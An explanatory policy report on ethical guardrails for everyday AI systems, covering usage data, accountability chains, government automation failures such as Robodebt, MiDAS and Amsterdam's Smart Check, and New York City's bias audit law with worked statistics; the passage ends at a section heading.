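# Ethical guardrails for AI systems in everyday use: what they require and who enforces them

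## Which AI systems are in everyday use, and what is an ethical guardrail?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people once thought needed human judgement, such as ranking job applications, recognising a face or answering a question in plain language. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which engineers give a program many past examples rather than writing out rules by hand, and the program finds patterns that it applies to new cases. An everyday AI system is an AI or automated system already used in a consumer product, a workplace or a public service. Ethical guardrails are duties that lawmakers and regulators impose or propose for such systems to make somebody in particular responsible for preventing or repairing the harm they can do.

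### Three kinds of system

Some everyday systems score people or make decisions about them. For example, a retailer that receives several thousand applications for a few dozen jobs might use software to score each one, and its recruiters then read only those near the top. Banks use similar software to decide who gets a loan, and public agencies use it to decide who qualifies for a benefit. A decision about work, credit, housing, education, health care or public benefits is a consequential decision, because a person's livelihood or health can depend on it.

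The practice is older than the current boom. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the human rights organisation the Council of Europe, describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort its applicants. The program learned from the school's earlier admission files and discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. A rejected applicant could not have seen this from her own result, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared many results.

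Other systems converse with people, and the best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a rash needs a doctor may well act on the answer, even though ChatGPT makes no decision for them. The conversations can also be intimate. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Harm from a conversation depends on what the person does next, and it can build up over weeks of exchanges that few other people see.

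Driver assistance belongs to a third kind, systems that act in the physical world. Cameras and other sensors track the lane markings and the car ahead, software steers and brakes, and the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. A mistake can injure someone within seconds, including a pedestrian who never chose to use the system. A more modest example is a doorbell with AI features, which about one in five US adults told Pew they have.

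This report groups AI systems by use rather than by technology. A company can use the same language model to answer customers' questions and to rank applicants. Ranking applicants is scoring, whatever the seller calls the product, and a rule that covered only "chatbots" would not apply to it.

### How many people use them

Chatbots now reach a large part of the public. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 news brief that cites Bloomberg. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew figures in Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). About a quarter of adults use them daily, as Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026.

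*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report for Elon University, gives a higher figure from a second American survey, in which 65% of US adults said in May that they had used a large language model in the past week. The figure is higher even though a question about one week should yield a lower share than a question about use in general. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and differences in question wording and choice of respondents probably account for much of it. Together, the surveys suggest that somewhere between half and two thirds of American adults use these tools. Six in ten told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth did not know whether they had.

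AI use at work is common but mostly occasional. According to the polling company Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, 53% of US employees said in August 2026 that they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

Estimates of how many US businesses use AI depend heavily on whether larger firms are given more weight. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. By early October the same survey's figure was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. These percentages count every business equally, whatever its size. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure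 of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that the share rose to 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is more useful for estimating how many people work under such systems.

Europe looks much the same on average. One in five EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to EU statistics agency figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, so a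 firm can evidently count as a user even if it uses AI very little.

A larger gap in all these numbers is that they cover the people and firms that use AI, but not the people whom AI scores. An applicant whose CV a hiring tool has discarded is not a user of that tool and may not know it exists. The surveys also count a firm that only drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same way as one that uses AI to make decisions about people. They are good evidence that the tools have spread widely, but they don't show how many consequential decisions the tools now shape.

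Since 19 October 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's questionnaire has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The bureau attributes the new wording to an executive order. The term could confuse anyone who looks up the American figures, because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, while the question's examples are still ordinary business software, such as customer service agents and sales forecasting.

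### From developer to affected person

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool, a supermarket chain buys a licence for it, and a woman applies for a job at one of the supermarkets. The software company is the developer, which EU law calls the provider. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for people. The applicant is the affected person. Other companies are often involved too. The developer may have built its tool on another company's language model, and the supermarket chain may have left the hiring to an agency.

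Someone has to define a good employee for a hiring tool, and that definition can lead to discrimination even if nobody intends it. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, gives the harmless-sounding example of defining a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people may live further from their work and lose more time to traffic and unreliable buses. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the tool will mark them down, even when they do the rest of the job better than their colleagues.

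It is hard to say who should answer for the result. The developer chose the definition but never meets the applicants, and the effect may show only once the tool is running in a real workplace. The supermarket does meet them, but it inherited the definition. As Zuiderveen Borgesius observes, an organisation that starts using AI rarely makes all the relevant choices about the system itself. The recruiter sees a score and has a long list to get through. People in that position may "rubber stamp" what the computer proposes because they lack time, context or skill, and some follow its advice to reduce their own share of the blame. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The applicant bears the loss and knows the least about its cause. She cannot tell whether she lost the job because of the definition of lateness, a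 gap in her CV or a stronger field of candidates.

Everyone along the chain can therefore blame someone else, often in good faith. The person harmed by a fault cannot prove it, and the people who could correct it do not see it. Deployers may also be adopting these tools with little preparation. In Gallup's August survey, 49% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. A plan for integrating AI is not a plan for preventing harm, but an employer without an integration plan is unlikely to have planned for harm.

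The chain differs for other kinds of system. OpenAI both builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it is developer and deployer at once. When another business builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, that business joins the chain as the deployer. In a car with driver assistance, the driver is both the operator and a possible victim, and the manufacturer's instruction to keep watching the road shifts part of the responsibility to the driver.

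Still, no AI system creates or deploys itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius insists that behind every automated decision is an organisation that chose to automate it. A law can identify that organisation and impose obligations on it.

### From a principle to a guardrail

An ethical guardrail establishes in advance who is accountable. It has five parts: the duty, the party bound by it, the evidence of compliance, the enforcer who acts on a breach, and the remedy for people harmed. The principle that "AI should be fair" suggests a duty but doesn't specify the other four parts.

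A drafter turning that principle into a guardrail for a hiring tool must first decide what "fair" means. It could mean that the tool passes women and men at similar rates, that it makes equally few mistakes about both, or that it ignores sex. These meanings can conflict, because a tool that has no information about an applicant's sex can still mark women down through other details, such as a career break. A drafter who chooses similar rates must then decide whom to bind, since the employer has the applicants' records but only the developer can change the software. A sensible draft gives each of them the task it can perform.

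| Part | "AI should be fair" | A possible duty for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Avoid unfairness, without saying what it is | Compare the rates at which the tool passes women and men, and applicants of different ethnic groups, before first use and every year; correct or withdraw the tool if the gap exceeds a set limit |
| Party bound | Nobody in particular | The employer arranges the test; the developer supplies access and documents, and corrects the software |
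| Evidence | None | A public report by an independent auditor, with records that the employer must keep |
| Enforcer | None | A regulator that can demand the records, fine either company and stop the tool's use |
| Remedy | None | A rejected applicant can have a person reconsider the application, and can claim compensation for unlawful treatment |

The duty in the table is an illustration, not a law in force. A test like this, which checks whether a system's results differ between groups, is called a bias audit.

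Each part does something the others cannot. Without an enforcer, the employer may drop the duty when it becomes expensive. Without evidence, the regulator has to wait for complaints from applicants who do not know they have grounds to complain. If the law provides a fine but no remedy, the woman who applied to the supermarket still has no job after the employer pays the state.

However, a duty this specific covers only the kinds of unfairness its drafter thought of. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that an AI system can sort people into new classes that do not match sex, skin colour or any other characteristic that discrimination law protects. For example, a tool might reject everyone who applies after midnight. If women and men of every background are equally likely to apply late, the tool passes the audit, and the rejected applicants have no claim under most discrimination statutes. The broad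 principle is still useful here, because it gives people a reason to say that the rule has a gap.

The table also shows why one rule will not fit every system. An annual comparison of pass rates, for example, makes no sense for software that keeps a car in its lane. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2018 against regulating AI in general, because different values are at stake in different sectors, and recommended considering separate rules for each sector. The European Union has since adopted a general law, the AI Act of 2024, but it also sets different duties for different uses.

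Software engineers use the word "guardrail" more narrowly, usually to mean a filter that checks what a user types into a chatbot, or what the chatbot is about to reply, and blocks certain material. A filter can be a good way to comply with a duty, but it is not itself a duty, and the company that installs it can loosen it without any outsider knowing. The filter is like a smoke alarm, and the duty is like the fire code that requires a landlord to install one, provides for inspections, and gives the tenant a claim if the landlord fails to do so.

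### Three routes to enforcement

How well a guardrail works depends largely on who enforces it. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Public bodies and private individuals can try to enforce a guardrail in three ways.

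New AI rules, such as the AI Act, set requirements specifically for AI systems and let regulators investigate and punish breaches. Existing law applies to AI as it does to other business activity, so agencies and prosecutors can use discrimination law, data protection law (the rules on handling personal information) and consumer protection law, which in the United States mainly forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Injured people can also sue a developer or deployer for compensation without waiting for a regulator to act.

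## What went wrong when governments automated decisions, and what checks followed?

Benefit offices have strong reasons to automate. They handle very large numbers of claims, and politicians press them to recover money paid to the wrong people. Automation is also risky there, because someone who loses a benefit by mistake can't turn to another provider and may have no savings to live on while they contest the decision. Three of the best-known failures of automated government, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, began with a benefit office looking for overpayments or fraud.

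### Robodebt: an average used as proof

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It used a simple formula, not machine learning. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the Department of Human Services took a person's income for the whole financial year from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, the department sent a letter, and the person had to explain the difference or face a debt.

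Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June, and truthfully declares that she has no income. The tax office has only her annual total, which the formula spreads evenly over 26 fortnights. It therefore assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight she spent on benefits, or A$13,000 that she did not earn in those months. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the formula implies that the department overpaid her by A$500 a fortnight, and she receives a demand for A$6,500. She owes nothing, and both the tax record and her declarations were correct.

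Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year. But as Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, explained in Austaxpolicy, many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and students are especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide. So the formula was least accurate for the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

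A mismatch like this one is a fair reason to question the recipient, but the department left it to the recipient to disprove the debt. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA, the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left five or more years before. By the time it ended, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*), an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

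Many people noticed the error early. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts, but the scheme continued. Each successful appeal cleared one person's debt without changing the formula. The government did not abandon debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, the same month lawyers filed a class action.

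Compensation has taken longer still. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Services Australia, the benefits agency, expects the claimants' law firm to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for a share, and the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action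 settlement approved*. Money cannot repair all of the harm, as two mothers who took part in the litigation had lost their sons to suicide after the young men received debt notices.

A binding legal check before launch would have stopped Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice attached. It also recommended that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, which would prevent them from shelving unwelcome advice without explanation. For automation, it recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. A bias audit would have been the wrong tool, because the formula's main fault was that it got people's incomes wrong,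 and the audit would have passed results that were equally wrong for men and women.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a reader

Michigan automated the even graver judgement of whether someone had committed fraud. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began deciding fraud cases with a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). A fraud finding normally requires an agency to conclude that the person lied on purpose, which a discrepancy between two records can't establish. The agency also used MiDAS to look back six years, so some accusations concerned claims from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the system's conclusions and that it had automatically added large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's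 *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet applies the 93% figure only to findings that no human had reviewed. A full review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85% of the accusations and began refunding US$20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

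The accused and their lawyers forced these corrections. The United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several claimants sued, and the state settled in 2017 by promising to notify people of accusations and give them time to respond. A separate class action began in 2015 on behalf of people whose wages and tax refunds the state had seized, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The state fought it for seven years. It agreed to pay US$20 million only after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could receive money, according to Michigan Public (2022).

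A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. About 3,000 people share it (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), with an average of less than US$7,000 each. It leaves out most of the tens of thousands whom the state had falsely accused, partly because eligibility depended on when the state first took their money. Two ordinary safeguards would have prevented most of the damage: having a staff member read each file before the agency accused anyone, and making sure a notice reached the claimant before the agency took any money.

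### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a profile and a harsh rule

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent high-scoring ones to officials for checking. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the scheme, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

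The model selected people to check. Under a separate rule, a parent who had filled in a form wrongly, or could not document a small payment to the childcare provider, might have to repay the benefit for a whole year, often tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into debt, and some into poverty. Parents, a lawyer who represented them, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the pattern, and it became a national scandal in 2019. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and it resigned the following month.

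A ban on using nationality, or a test comparing scores across groups, would have exposed the discrimination. Neither would have helped a Dutch-born parent who faced the same repayment demand for the same small mistake, because a fairer model mainly changes who suffers an unfair penalty. To protect those parents, the law needed to make repayment proportionate to the error.

### Canada's assessment before launch

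Governments have since tried to catch such faults earlier. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire with two sets of questions. The first scores the risk, based on the decision, the people it affects, the data and the possible harm. The second scores what the department has done to reduce that risk. If the department earns at least 80% of the points in the second set, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

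The final percentage places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Expected effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, easily reversed |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, likely to be reversible |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, hard to reverse |
| IV | Above 75% | Very high, irreversible |

The obligations grow with the level. At levels I and II a computer may decide alone, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending and administration. Departments must publish the completed assessment.

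This approach addresses several of the earlier failures. The directive covers systems that apply fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would cover a formula like Robodebt's, and it requires departments to consult their lawyers while a project is still an idea. However, each department scores its own system, using answers from the people who want to launch it. The directive also initially exempted existing systems, which are the most likely to have been built without any scrutiny.

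### Registers and how much they leave out

An impact assessment helps the officials who are building a system, while a public register lets journalists, lawyers and claimants find out whether an agency uses one at all. The Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022. Its entry for Smart Check, an Amsterdam welfare system, says that the system used 15 data points, that the city trained it on historical cases, and that an employee examined the applications it selected. Britain has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Departments were slow to comply, and in January 2025 a parliamentary committee counted only 33 published records for the whole of government.

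New York City's inventory is older and easier to measure. Local Law 35 of 2021 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation publishes the results in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). For 2025, 58 agencies took part and 19 of them reported 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. Some entries are quite informative. The city's child welfare agency discloses that it ranks open investigations by the predicted likelihood of severe harm, that a quality team can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and that the team's staff do not see the scores. However, the entry does not include how often the ranking is wrong.

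The other 39 agencies reported no tools. Many of those reports are plausible, but the Department of Buildings' is doubtful. The state comptroller, New York's elected auditor, had found the department using a tool connected with exterior wall inspections, yet it reported no tools for 2023 or 2025. At a hearing in October 2024, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked how the technology office verified such reports. Its representative, Alex Foard, answered that agencies certify their own compliance "and so we accept that certification", according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

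Agencies could also omit tools in good faith, because the definition covers only tools that use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis, help to make decisions, and materially affect the public. An agency with a system like Robodebt, which divided annual income by 26, could reasonably conclude that this calculation is not data analysis of that kind and leave the system off the list.

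In a follow-up audit published on 27 August 2026, state comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found that New York City had only partly carried out each of the three AI recommendations his office made in 2023. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city still lacked requirements for approving AI tools, procedures to ensure data quality, monitoring of accuracy and bias, and a definition of acceptable use. DiNapoli also said that the city has no complete AI inventory and no formal process for public concerns, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city had made progress on definitions, preliminary guidance and a risk assessment process, but agencies often took part in the assessments voluntarily.

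In late 2025, the New York City Council passed a remedy, a package of laws called the GUARD Act. According to the council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), the package creates an independent office to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints, sets citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation, and requires a public list of the systems that the office has assessed before use. The mayor's administration had to set up the office by June 2026. Around the time of the audit, it had budgeted six positions and announced little else.

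New York State's first inventory, published on 30 December 2025, is thinner. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed any programs, 19 in total. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed a document checker and a translation tool but left out the facial recognition software it has used since 2010. In an April 2025 audit of four state agencies, DiNapoli had already found that the department exempted this software from AI oversight, against the view of the state's technology office, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The director of that office told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". California did no better, reporting that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way.

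So the registers are useful mainly as a minimum list of the systems in use. They let the public ask about the systems listed, but a missing entry doesn't show that an agency has none. Even a complete register would not prove that the systems work well or correct their errors. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot on the city's MyCity website appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

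### Smart Check: what happened when a city followed the advice

Amsterdam's Smart Check comes close to a fair test of the recommended safeguards. The city began designing it in 2019, wanting to avoid a repeat of the national scandal. Caseworkers were sending welfare applications to investigators who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people for investigation and identify more of the applications with real errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

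The city took extensive precautions. The developers chose a type of model that people can inspect. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, tested for bias, entered the system in the public register and gave the code to journalists who asked. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which got some variables removed and then called on the city to abandon the project. The council wrote that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

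The bias tests required a definition of fairness, and the choice mattered a great deal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | What it shows | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
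| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not warrant investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. No adjustment could have removed all the gaps at once. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with about 47% of the Dutch applicants, and when underlying rates differ, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Those rates were uncertain because they came from past investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

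The city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness, reasoning that unnecessary investigations were the harm and every group should bear an equal part of it. The first model failed this standard when the city tested it on recent applications. It was 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

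To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less; among those who had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the association between a non-Western background and errors in the training data. The gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and people without children grew, and the city had not checked for it.

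Then the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that found a problem barely changed. According to Lighthouse Reports, part of the explanation is that more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of ordinary claimants, so a threshold that suited the training data flagged far too many people in the pilot. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

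According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city had only older human results to compare with the pilot's.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model but conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was free of discrimination. Groot Wassink later said he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

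Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, accepts that the city used every tool the responsible-AI field recommends, but he still thinks the project was a bad idea. He considers people's future behaviour impossible to predict, and questions whether a government may use data on citizens' past behaviour to judge what they will do. His objection has some merit, because none of the city's tests covered whether the system should exist, and the benefit recipients who raised that question were overruled. But the tests did help Amsterdam find its error within months, after about 1,600 applications. Australia took more than four years to find its own, and its system reached over 400,000 people. Rotterdam, which used a similar model to Amsterdam's, told Lighthouse that it had never tested for disproportionate effects on vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's precautions did not produce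 a fair model, but they gave officials evidence for stopping the project, and one official was willing to act on it.

### The case for automating anyway

When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. Nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, reasonably asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. An agency can test a model on thousands of old files before anyone's benefit depends on it, which it can't do with a caseworker's habits, and it can correct a fault in the model everywhere at once.

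Automation can also save time, and for a person waiting for rent money, a late decision may be nearly as bad as a wrong one. Several county welfare offices in New York State have used chatbots to handle a surge of calls after eligibility rules changed, Zou reported. But shorter waits help only if the answers are right, and projected improvements may not hold up in practice. Smart Check's advantage over caseworkers disappeared outside the laboratory.

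The harm an error does depends largely on how the agency uses the result. New York's child welfare agency uses its ranking to choose which investigations its quality team reviews. Most investigations would not be reviewed anyway, so a poor ranking wastes some of the reviewers' time and may miss a child whom a better one would have found, but it is not an accusation against a parent. In Michigan, a mistaken result led straight to a fine. De Zwart has suggested that a city could instead use the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied, in which case a mistake would usually result in an unnecessary letter.

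## What does a bias audit measure, and does requiring one work?

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require employers to obtain such a test for commercial software. The council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, and it is still in force in December 2026. The resulting public record shows what a bias audit can measure and what happens when a law depends on one.

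### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools" that screen applicants for a job or employees for a promotion. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The tool's developer has no duty under the law, though it may arrange an audit for its customers.

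The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or developer or hold a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors.

The law has a narrow scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two supermarkets use the same scoring software, one that interviews whoever scores highest needs an audit, but one that says it gives equal weight to the score and a manager's reading of the CV does not. Software that searches for people to invite to apply is also exempt. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age, disability or pregnancy.

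No audit result counts as a failure under New York City's Local Law 144. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action in response to an audit, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, can fine an employer for skipping the audit or the notice, but it refers complaints about discrimination itself to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

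### Reading an impact ratio

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of that group's applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. The tool therefore fails the four-fifths rule that US federal agencies have long used, under which they generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. But the rule is a rough guide, not the legal definition of discrimination, and it ignores the number of applicants.

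A significance test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. Overall, 93 of the 350 applicants passed, or 26.6%. If the tool treated men and women alike, the difference between two groups of these sizes would typically vary by about 4.8 percentage points (the standard error). The actual gap of 8 points is about 1.7 standard errors (the z value), below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

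The employer therefore has reason to investigate the tool, but not enough evidence to call it discriminatory. Three more successful women would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.51 to 1.06, includes both a severe disadvantage for women and none at all. Declaring the tool fair because the gap was "not significant" would be a worse mistake than declaring it discriminatory. The employer should collect more data and find out which inputs lower women's scores. If the same rates held for ten times as many applicants, z would be about 5.3, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

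The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If 30% of 20,000 men and 28.5% of 20,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the ratio test, but z is about 3.3, so the gap is small but almost certainly not due to chance. An auditor ought to report both the size of a gap and the uncertainty about it, but Local Law 144 requires only the ratio.

The impact ratio is erratic for small groups. In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they still publish the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically sound, but it mostly affects the same groups each time. Wright and colleagues found that the published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this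 reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

Missing data is a bigger problem, because many applicants do not state their race or sex and the city forbids auditors to guess. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how far the missing people could shift each result. If *x* applicants are of unknown sex, and all of them might be women, the women's true selection rate lies between

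(women selected) ÷ (women + *x*) and (women selected + *x*) ÷ (women + *x*).

With 50 unknowns in the example above, the rate could be anywhere from 33 ÷ 200 to 83 ÷ 200, and the ratio from 0.55 to 1.38. When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the method's assumption is deliberately extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

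Even a complete audit may describe other employers' applicants. The law lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's audit came from its own hiring. They think the audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably reported the same underlying analyses. An employer with too little data may use "test data" instead, for which the city sets no standard. One such audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats real people.

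### Scores and the median

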